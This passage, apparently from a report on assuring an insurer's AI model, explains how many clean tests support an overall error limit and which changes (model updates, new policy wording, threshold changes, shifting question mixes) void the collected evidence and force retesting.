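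Adding up separate bounds also requires more tests. An overall limit of 0.1% allows each of the insurer's three stages to fail at most 0.033% of the time. For 95% confidence in the total, each stage would need about 12,300 clean tests, or nearly 37,000 across all three. The insurer can support the same overall limit with 3,000 clean tests of the complete system. Separate tests are still useful for finding out which stage caused an error.

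### Changes that void the evidence

A model update voids the most. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* says that the structure of its guarantees survives an update, but that developers have to estimate every probability again from fresh runs. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, likewise warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and changes in operating context. The insurer could record the likely changes as defeaters in advance:

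| Change | What the insurer loses | What it can keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model, instructions or search tool | the error limit and the calibration of the threshold | the category rule and the structure of the argument |
| New policy wording | results for the affected categories | results for other categories, if the change doesn't affect them |
| Lower confidence threshold | the error limit | marks on answers the assistant already showed |
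| Different mix of questions | the average limit | category limits, if the questions within each category are similar |
| Different difficulty ratings | the plan for extra tests and reviews | the error limit |

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that updating a language model that evaluates other systems may change its judgements. An insurer that used such a model to mark its 3,000 answers would have to recheck the model's marks against experts' marks after each update. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a better score came from a better assistant or a more lenient marker.

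After updating the assistant, the insurer can reuse its old test questions only if nobody used them to improve the new release and customers still ask a similar mix of questions. Experts also have to mark the new answers, except those that say the same thing as the old ones, which can keep their old marks.

A change in the questions is harder to date than an update, because it can happen gradually. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes guarantees that weaken in proportion to the change instead of lapsing. This requires a way to measure how far apart two requests are in meaning, which doesn't yet exist for language models in general. Without one, the insurer has to assume that the assistant could get every new kind of question wrong. If 2% of accepted questions are about a government flood scheme that wasn't in the tests, the limit rises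 from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The insurer would do better to exclude questions about the scheme from the envelope until it has tested some.

Retesting also takes time: 20 working days for 3,000 answers, if the insurer's experts can mark 150 a day. If the supplier replaced its model every month, the evidence would be obsolete almost as soon as it was ready, so the insurer needs a contract that keeps the tested release available while the experts mark the next release's answers.
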